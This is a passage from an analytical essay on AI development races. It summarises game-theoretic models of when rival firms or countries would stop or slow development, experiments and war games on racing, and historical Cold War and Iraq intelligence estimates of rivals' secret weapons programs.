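A detection lag weakens this reasoning. The firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to the disaster until its rival learns that it has stopped. If the lag is long enough, racing until the disaster comes is an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. If detection is fast, and profits and danger meet some further conditions, the firms stop in every equilibrium, but they overshoot the safe stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the lag.

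Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 30% a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25%, and the firm discounts future profit at 10%. Suppose also that racing carries a constant disaster rate of 50% a year, which means a 39% chance of disaster within the first year. These figures are invented, but they meet the paper's conditions. With them, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. So when each firm knows that the other is rational, even slow detection is enough to keep them from racing forever.

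### Three zones of trust

Doubt about the rival does much more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. Trust is the probability a firm gives to its rival's being the rational type. With the same invented figures and an average lag of three years, a firm's possible futures are worth the following, in years of current profit:

- both firms stop now: 10
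- the rival stops now, and the firm races on until it learns of this: 6.84
- the firm stops now, and a rational rival follows when it finds out: 3.66
- both race until disaster: 1.82
- the firm stops, and the rival never does: 1.18

Two rational firms might plan to stop on the same day, but each is tempted to keep racing until it can confirm that the other has stopped. If the rival is rational, waiting leaves a firm worse off by 10 − 6.84 = 3.16. If the rival is the type that never stops, waiting leaves the firm better off by 1.82 − 1.18 = 0.64. Both firms will keep to the plan if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.64 ÷ 3.16, a probability of about 17%.

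Stopping first, with no plan, takes more trust. A firm that does so gains 3.66 − 1.82 = 1.84 if its rival is rational and loses 0.64 if it isn't, so it needs a probability of at least 26%. The two thresholds divide trust into three zones:

- **Low trust, below 17%.** Neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and the disaster is certain to come eventually.
- **Medium trust, from 17% to 26%.** Rational firms may both stop at once or may both race forever. Each outcome is an equilibrium, and which one happens depends on what the firms expect of each other.
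- **High trust, above 26%.** Stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and there is a limit on how likely two rational firms are to race forever. At 50% trust that limit is 12%, and it falls quickly as trust rises.

Faster detection lowers the trust a firm needs to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. It also makes waiting for confirmation cheaper, which undermines a plan to stop together. If the average lag falls from three years to two, the value of waiting for confirmation of a rational rival's stop rises from 6.84 to 7.5, while the value of stopping together stays at 10. Putting other lags into the paper's formulas gives these thresholds:

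| Average detection lag | Firms always race if trust is below | High trust begins at |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 15% | 32% |
| 3 years | 17% | 26% |
| 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| 1 year | 13% | 13% |
| 3 months | 9% | 9% |

The medium zone disappears at detection lags of two years or less. Two firms that each have 18% trust in the other can agree to stop together when the lag is three years. At two years they cannot, because each would rather wait and see. At one year, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so restraint is possible again. A modest improvement in detection can therefore prevent restraint, but only for firms within a fairly narrow range of trust.

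A firm that makes a worst-case assessment treats its rival as the type that never stops, so its trust is zero and it races at every lag in the table. Better detection cannot help it much, because the threshold stays above about 7% even with instant detection. This is partly because a firm that stops cannot restart, even if it sees its rival still racing and wants to.

The thresholds are low compared with the 60% in the first example because the assumed disaster rate is so high. If the chance of disaster in the first year of racing were 30% instead of 39%, firms with a three-year lag would always race when their trust was below about 38%. Two firms that agree about each other's character but disagree about the danger may therefore behave differently. A sane rival that thinks AI is safe will act like the type that never stops, so a developer also needs to know how dangerous its rival thinks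 AI is.

Fudenberg and Koh discuss what happens if the danger continues after firms stop, as it might if systems already in use remained hazardous. A firm then gains less by stopping, because it faces the existing danger either way. Only growth in the risk can restrain the firm. A high but steady risk makes it more willing to continue, since it has less of a future to protect.

### Slowing to the speed of safety work

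*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) drops the rule that stopping is permanent. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, anywhere from a full halt to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Pacing means that the firms advance together at the speed of safety research.

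Suppose that safety research moves at half of full speed, and keep the 30%, 25% and 10% from the earlier example. If racing ahead of safety brings a constant disaster rate, the paper's two cutoffs come to 2.5% and 15% a year:

- **Below 2.5%,** racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the disaster.
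- **From 2.5% to 15%,** racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms do better by pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
- **Above 15%,** pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

These rates are far lower than the 50% in the earlier example. Only a severe danger justifies stopping for good, because the firm gives up all further growth, while a firm that paces gives up only the growth beyond what safety research allows. If safety research sped up to 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 6%.

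The middle range is a trust dilemma, and a firm can gain little by racing instead of slowing alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a slight lead considers slowing until its rival catches up, though the rival will race throughout. Slowing is worth 0.3396 per unit of the firm's starting profit, and racing is worth 0.3448, or 1.5% more. The firm therefore keeps racing, although both firms would be better off pacing.

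So far each firm sees the other's true capability. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal model becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can now pretend to pace while racing in private. When its rival finds out, the rival races too, but the cheating firm keeps the lead it has built. With safety research at half of full speed and a lag of two years, that lead equals one year of full-speed work. The longer the lag, the more cheating pays, and at some length pacing stops being an equilibrium. With the figures used here, the longest lag that still allows pacing is:

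- about 6 months if the disaster rate is 3% a year
- about 2.6 years if it is 5%
- about 9 years if it is 10%

Beyond that lag, each firm would race even if it were certain that its rival was pacing. Secrecy has then turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, and a less pessimistic view of the rival would not stop either firm from racing. This problem differs from worst-case assessment because both firms may judge each other's intentions correctly and still race. Shortening the lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing at any lag.

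This version of the model assumes that an AI system creates no risk until its developer deploys it to the public. But if a company uses an unreleased system for its own research, much of the risk may arise during the hidden period, and its rival would be exposed without knowing it.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues ask in their May 2026 paper when two countries would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each country either races or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused for safety, there is none. A country that pauses can still win later, but it gives up speed. Four outcomes, which they call worlds, are possible:

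- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause.
- **Trust:** each pauses if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Preemption:** both race.

Which world the countries are in depends mainly on the gap between them and on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which luck plays a small part. A lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

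| Catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe win | Countries are level | One country leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 times as bad | Trust | Subversion |
| 6 times as bad | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 times as bad | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Beliefs about the rival's intentions matter only in the Trust world, which exists only when the countries are close. There, how confident a country must be that its rival will pause depends heavily on how bad it thinks catastrophe would be. A country level with its rival that thinks catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that the other will. If it thinks catastrophe is six times as bad, 13% is enough. A government that takes the danger seriously can therefore be quite suspicious of its rival and still have reason to pause.

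Exaggerating a rival's technology could also do harm here. Suppose that a country actually leads by 0.2 and considers a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good. If it knows its lead, it will pause whatever its rival does. If alarming reports convince it that the two are level, it will pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too, so it will probably race. Roussel and colleagues do not model such mistakes, but they suspect that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium stable in more cases. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that ignorance of capabilities can make a race safer.

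The results depend heavily on the assumed probabilities. A pause that removes all danger is worth much more than one that only reduces it, and nobody knows whether a pause would make superintelligence completely safe. The countries must also either race or pause fully, which leaves out continuing more slowly, the option that supports cooperation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They choose only once, so neither can pause, check on the other and reconsider.

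### Governments are not firms

Fudenberg and Koh built both of their models for firms but suggest that the models may also apply to the United States and China. Some differences between governments and firms favour restraint. A firm in these models loses only its profits in a disaster, whereas a government should also care about the deaths. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted losses to society.

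Other differences favour racing. A firm can profit in second place, but a government may care mostly about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a score equal to its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and concludes that countries will cut safety to the minimum. That follows almost automatically, because the score contains no penalty for a disaster. The paper justifies this by arguing that defeat by a rival is a more immediate danger than misaligned AI. If officials think this way, better information about the rival's restraint will not slow them down, but the formula doesn't describe officials who also fear a disaster.

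Governments also change hands. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces elections every four years and may choose a policy that makes little sense for the country in the long run. A rival judging whether the United States will keep to a pause has to consider the next president too, which lowers its trust even if the current one is sincere.

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can only race, slow down or stop, so a firm that falls behind loses profit but has no reason to fear conquest. Governments can also use force. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a country that is about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI and wants to convince its rival that it won't use that advantage to dominate. If the rival doesn't believe this, it may attack first. A government therefore has to worry both about whether its rival will stop and about what the rival would do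 after winning.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two countries that face a prisoner's dilemma without monitoring. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1 from a joint race, while a country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond. If inspectors discover the advance in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating, since 32% × 1 + 68% × 3.2 is about 2.5. Monitoring can therefore remove the temptation without being nearly perfect, but at that discovery rate a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success. A government that cares about that chance, and not only about its rival's incentives, will want much better monitoring.

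The agreement becomes harder to monitor the longer it lasts. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a secret program that starts later makes faster progress. At the beginning, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, although the visible gap has not changed. Inspectors therefore have less time to find a secret program, and monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth its cost for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the countries never agree.

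A government may therefore be reasoning correctly if it becomes more nervous as a pause goes on, even without new evidence of cheating. However, Gan's result depends on the assumption that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same example, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first even if it waits out the full three-year pause while the laggard cheats from the first day.

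## Experiments and war games

The race models show what competitors would do if they reasoned correctly. Experiments can show what people actually do, and they let a researcher change one player's beliefs about a rival while holding everything else constant. Very few researchers have used this method to study AI. Most of the relevant work concerns military crises or uses games in which the rival hides little.

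### A race between paid strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". The rules were:

1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
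2. Each round also pays a few points, and Unsafe pays more than Safe whatever the opponent does.
3. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last.
4. Whoever has taken more steps at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players split the prize.
5. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

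The table shows a player's average earnings in points under these rules, for a race of nine rounds (the expected length) in which players never change their choice. It then shows how often the real players chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
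| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

At 10%, always choosing Unsafe is the better strategy. At 60% and 90%, the choice between always Safe and always Unsafe is a trust dilemma, where a player does best to match the opponent. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would each have earned about eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time.

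Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Both predictions failed. The rate of Unsafe choices was higher in the 10% group, but the researchers added that group later, and 67 of its 97 players were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference was not statistically significant.

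The researchers then searched 2,888 choices by 338 participants for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. In one of their simpler regressions, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the opponent would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. The type of regression they had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of recklessness, gives a smaller effect that narrowly misses statistical significance. In that regression, a 50% chance would rise to 57% for a player who has just chosen Safe in a level race. Some of the larger effect may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout.

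The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is thinner. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player one step ahead was somewhat less likely to choose Unsafe next, say 43% instead of 50%. This difference is barely significant in a regression that includes each player's first choice, and not significant without it. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. All these regressions explain very little of the variation in players' choices, and a rate of 56% is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. The experiment is weak evidence that laggards gamble, and somewhat better evidence that recklessness spreads from one competitor to the other.

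The game offers limited evidence about worst-case assessment because no player had a secret program. After every round, players saw their opponent's choice, progress and accumulated risk. They were reacting to corner-cutting they had seen, whereas a developer that assumes the worst reacts to corner-cutting it has only imagined.

The opening round was the only one in which players had no information about their opponent. Many chose Unsafe then, and those who did tended to choose it more often later. They may have feared that the opponent would do the same, or they may just have wanted the prize. Players reported in a questionnaire afterwards what they had expected the opponent to do, but the analysis does not use their answers.

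The setback also fell only on the player who had taken the risk, unlike the shared disasters in the race models.

### How Americans and Chinese read each other's moves

Political scientists have studied how people interpret a rival's ambiguous behaviour, though in military confrontations rather than AI development. For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran matching survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics. Abbe (2026) describes the results in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph. Respondents read about a confrontation in the South China Sea or around Hawaii. Those in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. Chinese respondents judged American intentions much more harshly than Americans judged Chinese ones.

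The researchers also asked some respondents to consider the other side's view before answering, a common recommendation for calming a security dilemma. Americans who did this became more willing to answer a conciliatory move with one of their own. Chinese respondents became more willing to escalate, because they took the conciliatory move as a sign of weakness. If Chinese officials thought like these respondents, an American lab that slowed down to reassure China might encourage its rival to speed up, and Americans who assumed that the Chinese think as they do would not expect this.

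Kertzer and colleagues collected their data in 2016, and Abbe suspects that Americans have since moved closer to the Chinese pattern. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. The finding about Chinese respondents is also open to dispute. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of existing survey and experimental data from both countries, reports that considering the other side's perspective made people less inclined to escalate.

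Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about things that should, in theory, make a rival less frightening, such as economic ties, nuclear weapons and the ability to tell offensive forces from defensive ones. None of the prompts did much to reduce the perceived threat. However, a survey prompt of a sentence or two is a mild treatment, and an inspector's report that a particular data centre is idle might persuade people whom a general reminder does not.

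Abbe also describes an experiment relevant to mirror-imaging, in which Daniel Ames and colleagues asked American adults about military activity in the South China Sea. The respondents wanted it to decrease but generally thought that Chinese citizens wanted China to escalate. Those who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that the Chinese shared their preference, while those who felt different relied on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and eager to dominate. Mirror-imaging made these Americans less alarmed because they projected a wish for calm onto the other side, whereas an executive who wants to race would project a wish to race onto rivals.

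People also forget what the other side cannot see. In another experiment that Abbe recounts, Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar had students move objects around a grid on the instructions of a partner who could see only some of the objects. American students failed to allow fully for the partner's view in 24% of trials, while Chinese students almost never did. A later comparison of British and Taiwanese adults found similar errors in both groups, so the difference between cultures may depend on the task. A lab that has quietly paused its most dangerous work could make the same mistake by expecting its rival to give it credit for restraint the rival cannot observe.

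### Mentioning China in questions about AI

Researchers could ask two random groups of people how strictly the government should regulate AI, and mention China to only one of them. The difference between the groups' answers would measure how much the thought of a rival reduces support for caution. American pollsters have asked similar questions but have not run that comparison.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, from April 2026, reports that most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result. Most Americans also care about the lead, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to be the world's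 leader in developing AI. Evidently many people want their country to be ahead but would not give up safety rules for it. A forced choice shows which of two things people prefer, but not how they would have answered if nobody had mentioned China.

An older survey experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested ways of describing an AI arms race to Americans. The researchers concluded that anyone warning the public about such a race needs to explain the policy trade-offs. They also suspected that news coverage of China catching up had shaped Americans' beliefs about Chinese AI. One estimate at the time put China's AI capability at about half that of the United States. The researchers called for studies of how accurate information about both countries would change opinion. Such studies would directly test whether correcting an inflated estimate makes people more willing to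 wait before deploying AI.

### Playing out an AI race

War games include the secrecy that the online race lacked. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team must choose two policy actions and divide its research effort among possible technologies before learning what the other teams have done that turn. A facilitator then works out all the results together.

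*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted between four and five hours on average. It reports that races between teams destabilised the simulated world. Teams often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the direction of AI development.

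The paper presents what the three senior facilitators of the games said they had learned when an expert in gathering structured judgements questioned them. This is a sensible way to collect ideas about what could happen, but it does not measure how often teams chose speed over safety, or what they believed about their rivals when they did. Facilitators probably remember a dramatic collapse better than an uneventful session, and several of the paper's authors helped to design the game.

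The game's design may also encourage racing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the game deals with conditions resembling a race to advanced AI, so a team that races may be doing what it thinks the exercise is for. One aim, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the exercise originated, is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to policy teams in government and business. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes earlier tests of the game at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. Groups that differ so much in size are hard to compare, which is a much bigger problem for measurement than for teaching.

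War games could still produce better evidence if facilitators gave some teams a sober briefing on a rival's hidden research and others an alarming one, then compared how much safety work the teams dropped.

### Experienced people

The volunteers in most of these experiments have never made decisions about a rival state. Kertzer combined 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with ordinary citizens given the same treatment, and concluded in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Results from the public may therefore be a guide to how officials would respond, though the comparison did not cover decisions about deploying AI.

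Officials also decide in groups, and experiments give little reason to rely on colleagues to catch mistakes. In three large experiments for *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and others found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour confrontation, such as reading hostile intent into an opponent's actions. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less in response to new information. If committees treat estimates of a rival's technology in the same way, they could keep believing an alarming first report despite later evidence against it. However, resolve is a matter of will, and committees may handle technical estimates differently.

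The most relevant evidence from professionals concerns what they are willing to say. Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 people who worked for or had ties to American think tanks and research organisations for *Under Pressure*; 43% had some government experience. A random half were asked to give their names at the start. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, this did not make answers tougher on China on average. But 22% of respondents said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, usually more confrontational ones, and these respondents did give more hawkish answers when asked for their names.

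Cerny and Truex also interviewed 55 people in the field, some of whom said they framed their recommendations in terms of threats to make them more persuasive. One called the result "hawkflation". Such threat inflation could make an official's advisers appear more certain about China than they are.

The finding is tentative because only 6.3% of the people invited completed the survey, and the researchers had not planned the comparison that produced the effect. They also asked about pressure at the end of the survey, so having to give a name may have influenced who reported it. But only the researchers could see the names, and pressure in front of an employer or a congressional committee is presumably stronger.

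None of these studies tested the situation described in the argument about hasty deployment, in which experienced officials receive an ambiguous report on a rival's hidden AI and must make a decision about their own testing. The online race comes closest to the decision to cut safety work, but its players could see their rival. The surveys cover how people interpret a rival's moves but not decisions about deployment. A researcher could give half the officials in an exercise a report that puts the chance of a secret program at 5%, and the other half a report that presents the program as fact. If both groups cut their testing by the same amount, something other than the worst-case estimate would be causing their haste.

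## Past intelligence estimates compared with what was later found

Intelligence analysts have estimated rivals' secret weapons programs since the 1940s. Archives, inspectors, defectors and satellites have since revealed what many of those programs contained, so anyone can now check the estimates. The famous cases include both large overestimates and large underestimates.

### Five hundred bombers

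In the 1950s the United States had almost no sources inside the Soviet armed forces, so analysts relied heavily on parades. At the Aviation Day show near Moscow in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range jet bomber, flying past in three groups. Air Force analysts reasoned that about twice as many must exist. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of these estimates, says that the same ten planes apparently circled and flew past again. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this theory.

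The forecast of Soviet bomber numbers depended on much more than the count at an air show, which a trick could have distorted. The Air Force worked out the floor space of the Moscow bomber factory from captured German photographs. It then assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its workers would get steadily faster, and that a second factory would soon open. In their official joint estimate of 1956, the intelligence agencies predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bison bombers.

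Kaplan finds that these rested on a further assumption. American studies had concluded that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy what analysts believed were their targets. Analysts therefore came to expect the number that the worst case required, and welcomed any evidence that fitted it. According to the CIA's history, analysts were also mirror-imaging when they expected Soviet bombers to develop through the same stages as American ones, ending in a large fleet like the B-52s. But the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of another heavy bomber, the Bear.

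A group of CIA economists found the mistake by reading tail numbers in photographs taken near the factory. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making planes in batches of five, and the Air Force had assumed ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was small and that ten fitted its other assumptions. It did fit, because the Air Force had chosen those assumptions to be consistent with it. Army intelligence, whose service competed with the Air Force for money, sided with the economists.

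The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* reports that flights over nine Soviet bomber bases between 20 June and 10 July 1956 found no Bison bombers. This is hard to reconcile with a popular account in which a U-2 spy plane photographed 30 Bisons at one airfield that July, and analysts worsened their overestimate by multiplying that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases. Photographs from these flights helped the White House turn down Air Force requests for extra B-52s, although the United States still built almost 750 of them.

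### The same number, in missiles

The bomber forecast was discredited in 1957, just as the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik. By Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. That November, the official estimate was that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if they hurried.

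In the same month, a panel of outside experts, first chaired by H. Rowan Gaither, delivered *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually called the Gaither report. It warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch an ICBM attack, and that America's bomber force would be "almost completely vulnerable" to it. The panel relied on Air Force figures and wanted military spending to rise by about half. Eisenhower kept the report secret and mostly ignored it, but somebody leaked its conclusions to the press.

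The official estimate of February 1960 forecast how many ICBMs would be on launchers, ready to fire. The table compares this forecast with the Air Force's figures and the number that analysts later established. All the figures come from the volume edited by Bird and Bird.

| Date | Actual launchers | Official forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
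| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Air Force's figure for that date was well within the official range.

The agencies split more sharply that August, when the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet missiles for mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. A big Soviet missile force justified a big American one, which the Air Force would own, so the ranking matches what each service stood to gain. Other analysts dismissed the lowest figure, partly because the Army and Navy also had budgets to defend and partly because the head of Navy intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. That figure was nevertheless the closest to the truth, so knowing who benefited from an estimate was a poor guide to whether it was right.

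Evidence against the high figures was available well before 1961. A panel advising the CIA had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August it had counted only 15. The CIA analyst Roland Inlow estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force answered that the United States was looking in the wrong places. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, gave briefings on missiles supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. A worst-case estimate defended this way is very hard to refute, because a failure to find missiles is taken as evidence that they are well hidden.

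The Soviets contributed to the overestimate. In February 1959 their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production of ICBMs was under way, and a CIA paper that June treated this as fact. In reality the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that the leadership had decided to build only a handful and wait for a better model. American analysts mistook continued testing of the old missile for a sign that the Soviets meant to deploy it widely.

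In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the estimates were now based on what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. The analysts had moved from something like a worst case towards a best estimate. Senators, led by Lyndon Johnson, demanded to know why the basis had changed, and some suspected a cover-up. In 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's head of intelligence, sensibly suggested that the estimate give both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had.

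Few people outside the agencies knew how much the analysts disagreed. Senator Stuart Symington, the loudest critic of Eisenhower's defence policy, took his figures from the Air Force. One of his informants was an executive at Convair, which made an American ICBM. Strategists at RAND, which worked for the Air Force, tried to be careful by testing their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, but they didn't know that some agencies were forecasting 50.

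According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programs at once. Johnson, by then president, said privately in 1967, "We were building things we didn't need to build." The dispute also encouraged risky intelligence-gathering. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 sent to photograph suspected missile sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later.

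### Team B

American analysts overestimated Soviet missiles in the 1950s but underestimated them for much of the 1960s, when several estimates forecast fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union went on to deploy. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused the CIA of chronic underestimation, and in 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let 16 outsiders independently review the secret evidence. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and a third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims. The third panel is the one people remember as Team B.

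Pipes accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. He argued that its analysts assumed Soviet leaders shared the American view that nobody could win a nuclear war, when Soviet planners were preparing to win one. He was partly right, because Soviet military doctrine, as Betts later pointed out in his own work on intelligence, was plainly offensive, and the generals meant to seize every advantage if war came. But there was much more evidence that the political leaders would do almost anything to avoid nuclear war. Team B treated Soviet plans for fighting a war as evidence that the Soviet Union was willing to start one.

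Team B's forecasts about weapons are easier to check. It said the Soviets would probably have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and they had 235. The panel also looked for a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound. It found no evidence of one, called the absence hard to understand, and suggested that some such systems might already be in service. Team B reasonably objected that the official estimate treated the chance of advanced Soviet work in this field as zero, but that objection did not justify suggesting, without evidence, that a system might already be deployed.

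After reading the declassified files, Garthoff concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. Pipes still maintained in 2003 that events had proved him right about Soviet strategy. The panel's errors are less surprising given that its members were chosen from people already alarmed about the Soviet Union. Somebody leaked the findings after the 1976 election, and they gave intellectual support to the arms build-up that began under Carter and grew under Reagan. It is unclear how much of that build-up would have happened anyway, particularly after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

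### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, the agency circulated the same two dates again. By then an Air Force plane had collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific, and scientists were analyzing it.

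Analysts had thought a shortage of uranium ore would slow the Soviet bomb program, and they did not know how much Soviet scientists had learned from spies inside the American project. Condescension also contributed to the error. Kaplan says the Navy intelligence chief who doubted the Soviet bomb had worked on the American one and could not believe anyone else was smart enough to repeat it. An executive who is sure no foreign lab could match his own engineers would make a similar mistake.

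The United States had expected to remain the only nuclear power for several more years, and it planned its defences accordingly. The first Soviet atomic test came as a surprise, and President Truman reacted hastily, ordering work on the hydrogen bomb within five months. An estimate that is too low can therefore hurry a government, as an inflated one can, because when it proves wrong, officials discover that the rival is years ahead of where they thought it was and wonder what else they have missed.

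### Iraq, underrated and then overrated

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts generally thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. International inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong. When the bombing started, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors eventually found more than twenty. Later estimates of how much longer Iraq would have needed to make a bomb ranged from about a year to several years.

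Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, enormous electromagnetic machines that the United States used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts were watching for purchases of modern centrifuge parts and did not expect anyone to revive such an old method. This mirror-imaging, together with Iraqi deception, led them to underestimate Iraq's program. In June 1991 inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying calutron parts away from a site they had asked to see, and Iraqi guards fired into the air to keep them back.

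The discovery shaped how analysts assessed Iraq for the next twelve years. They had once taken a lack of evidence to mean a lack of weapons, and they were determined not to repeat the mistake. In October 2002 the official estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, had probably stockpiled 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear program.

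After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country. It found a small number of old, abandoned chemical shells but no stockpiles. Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year. The errors were of several kinds:

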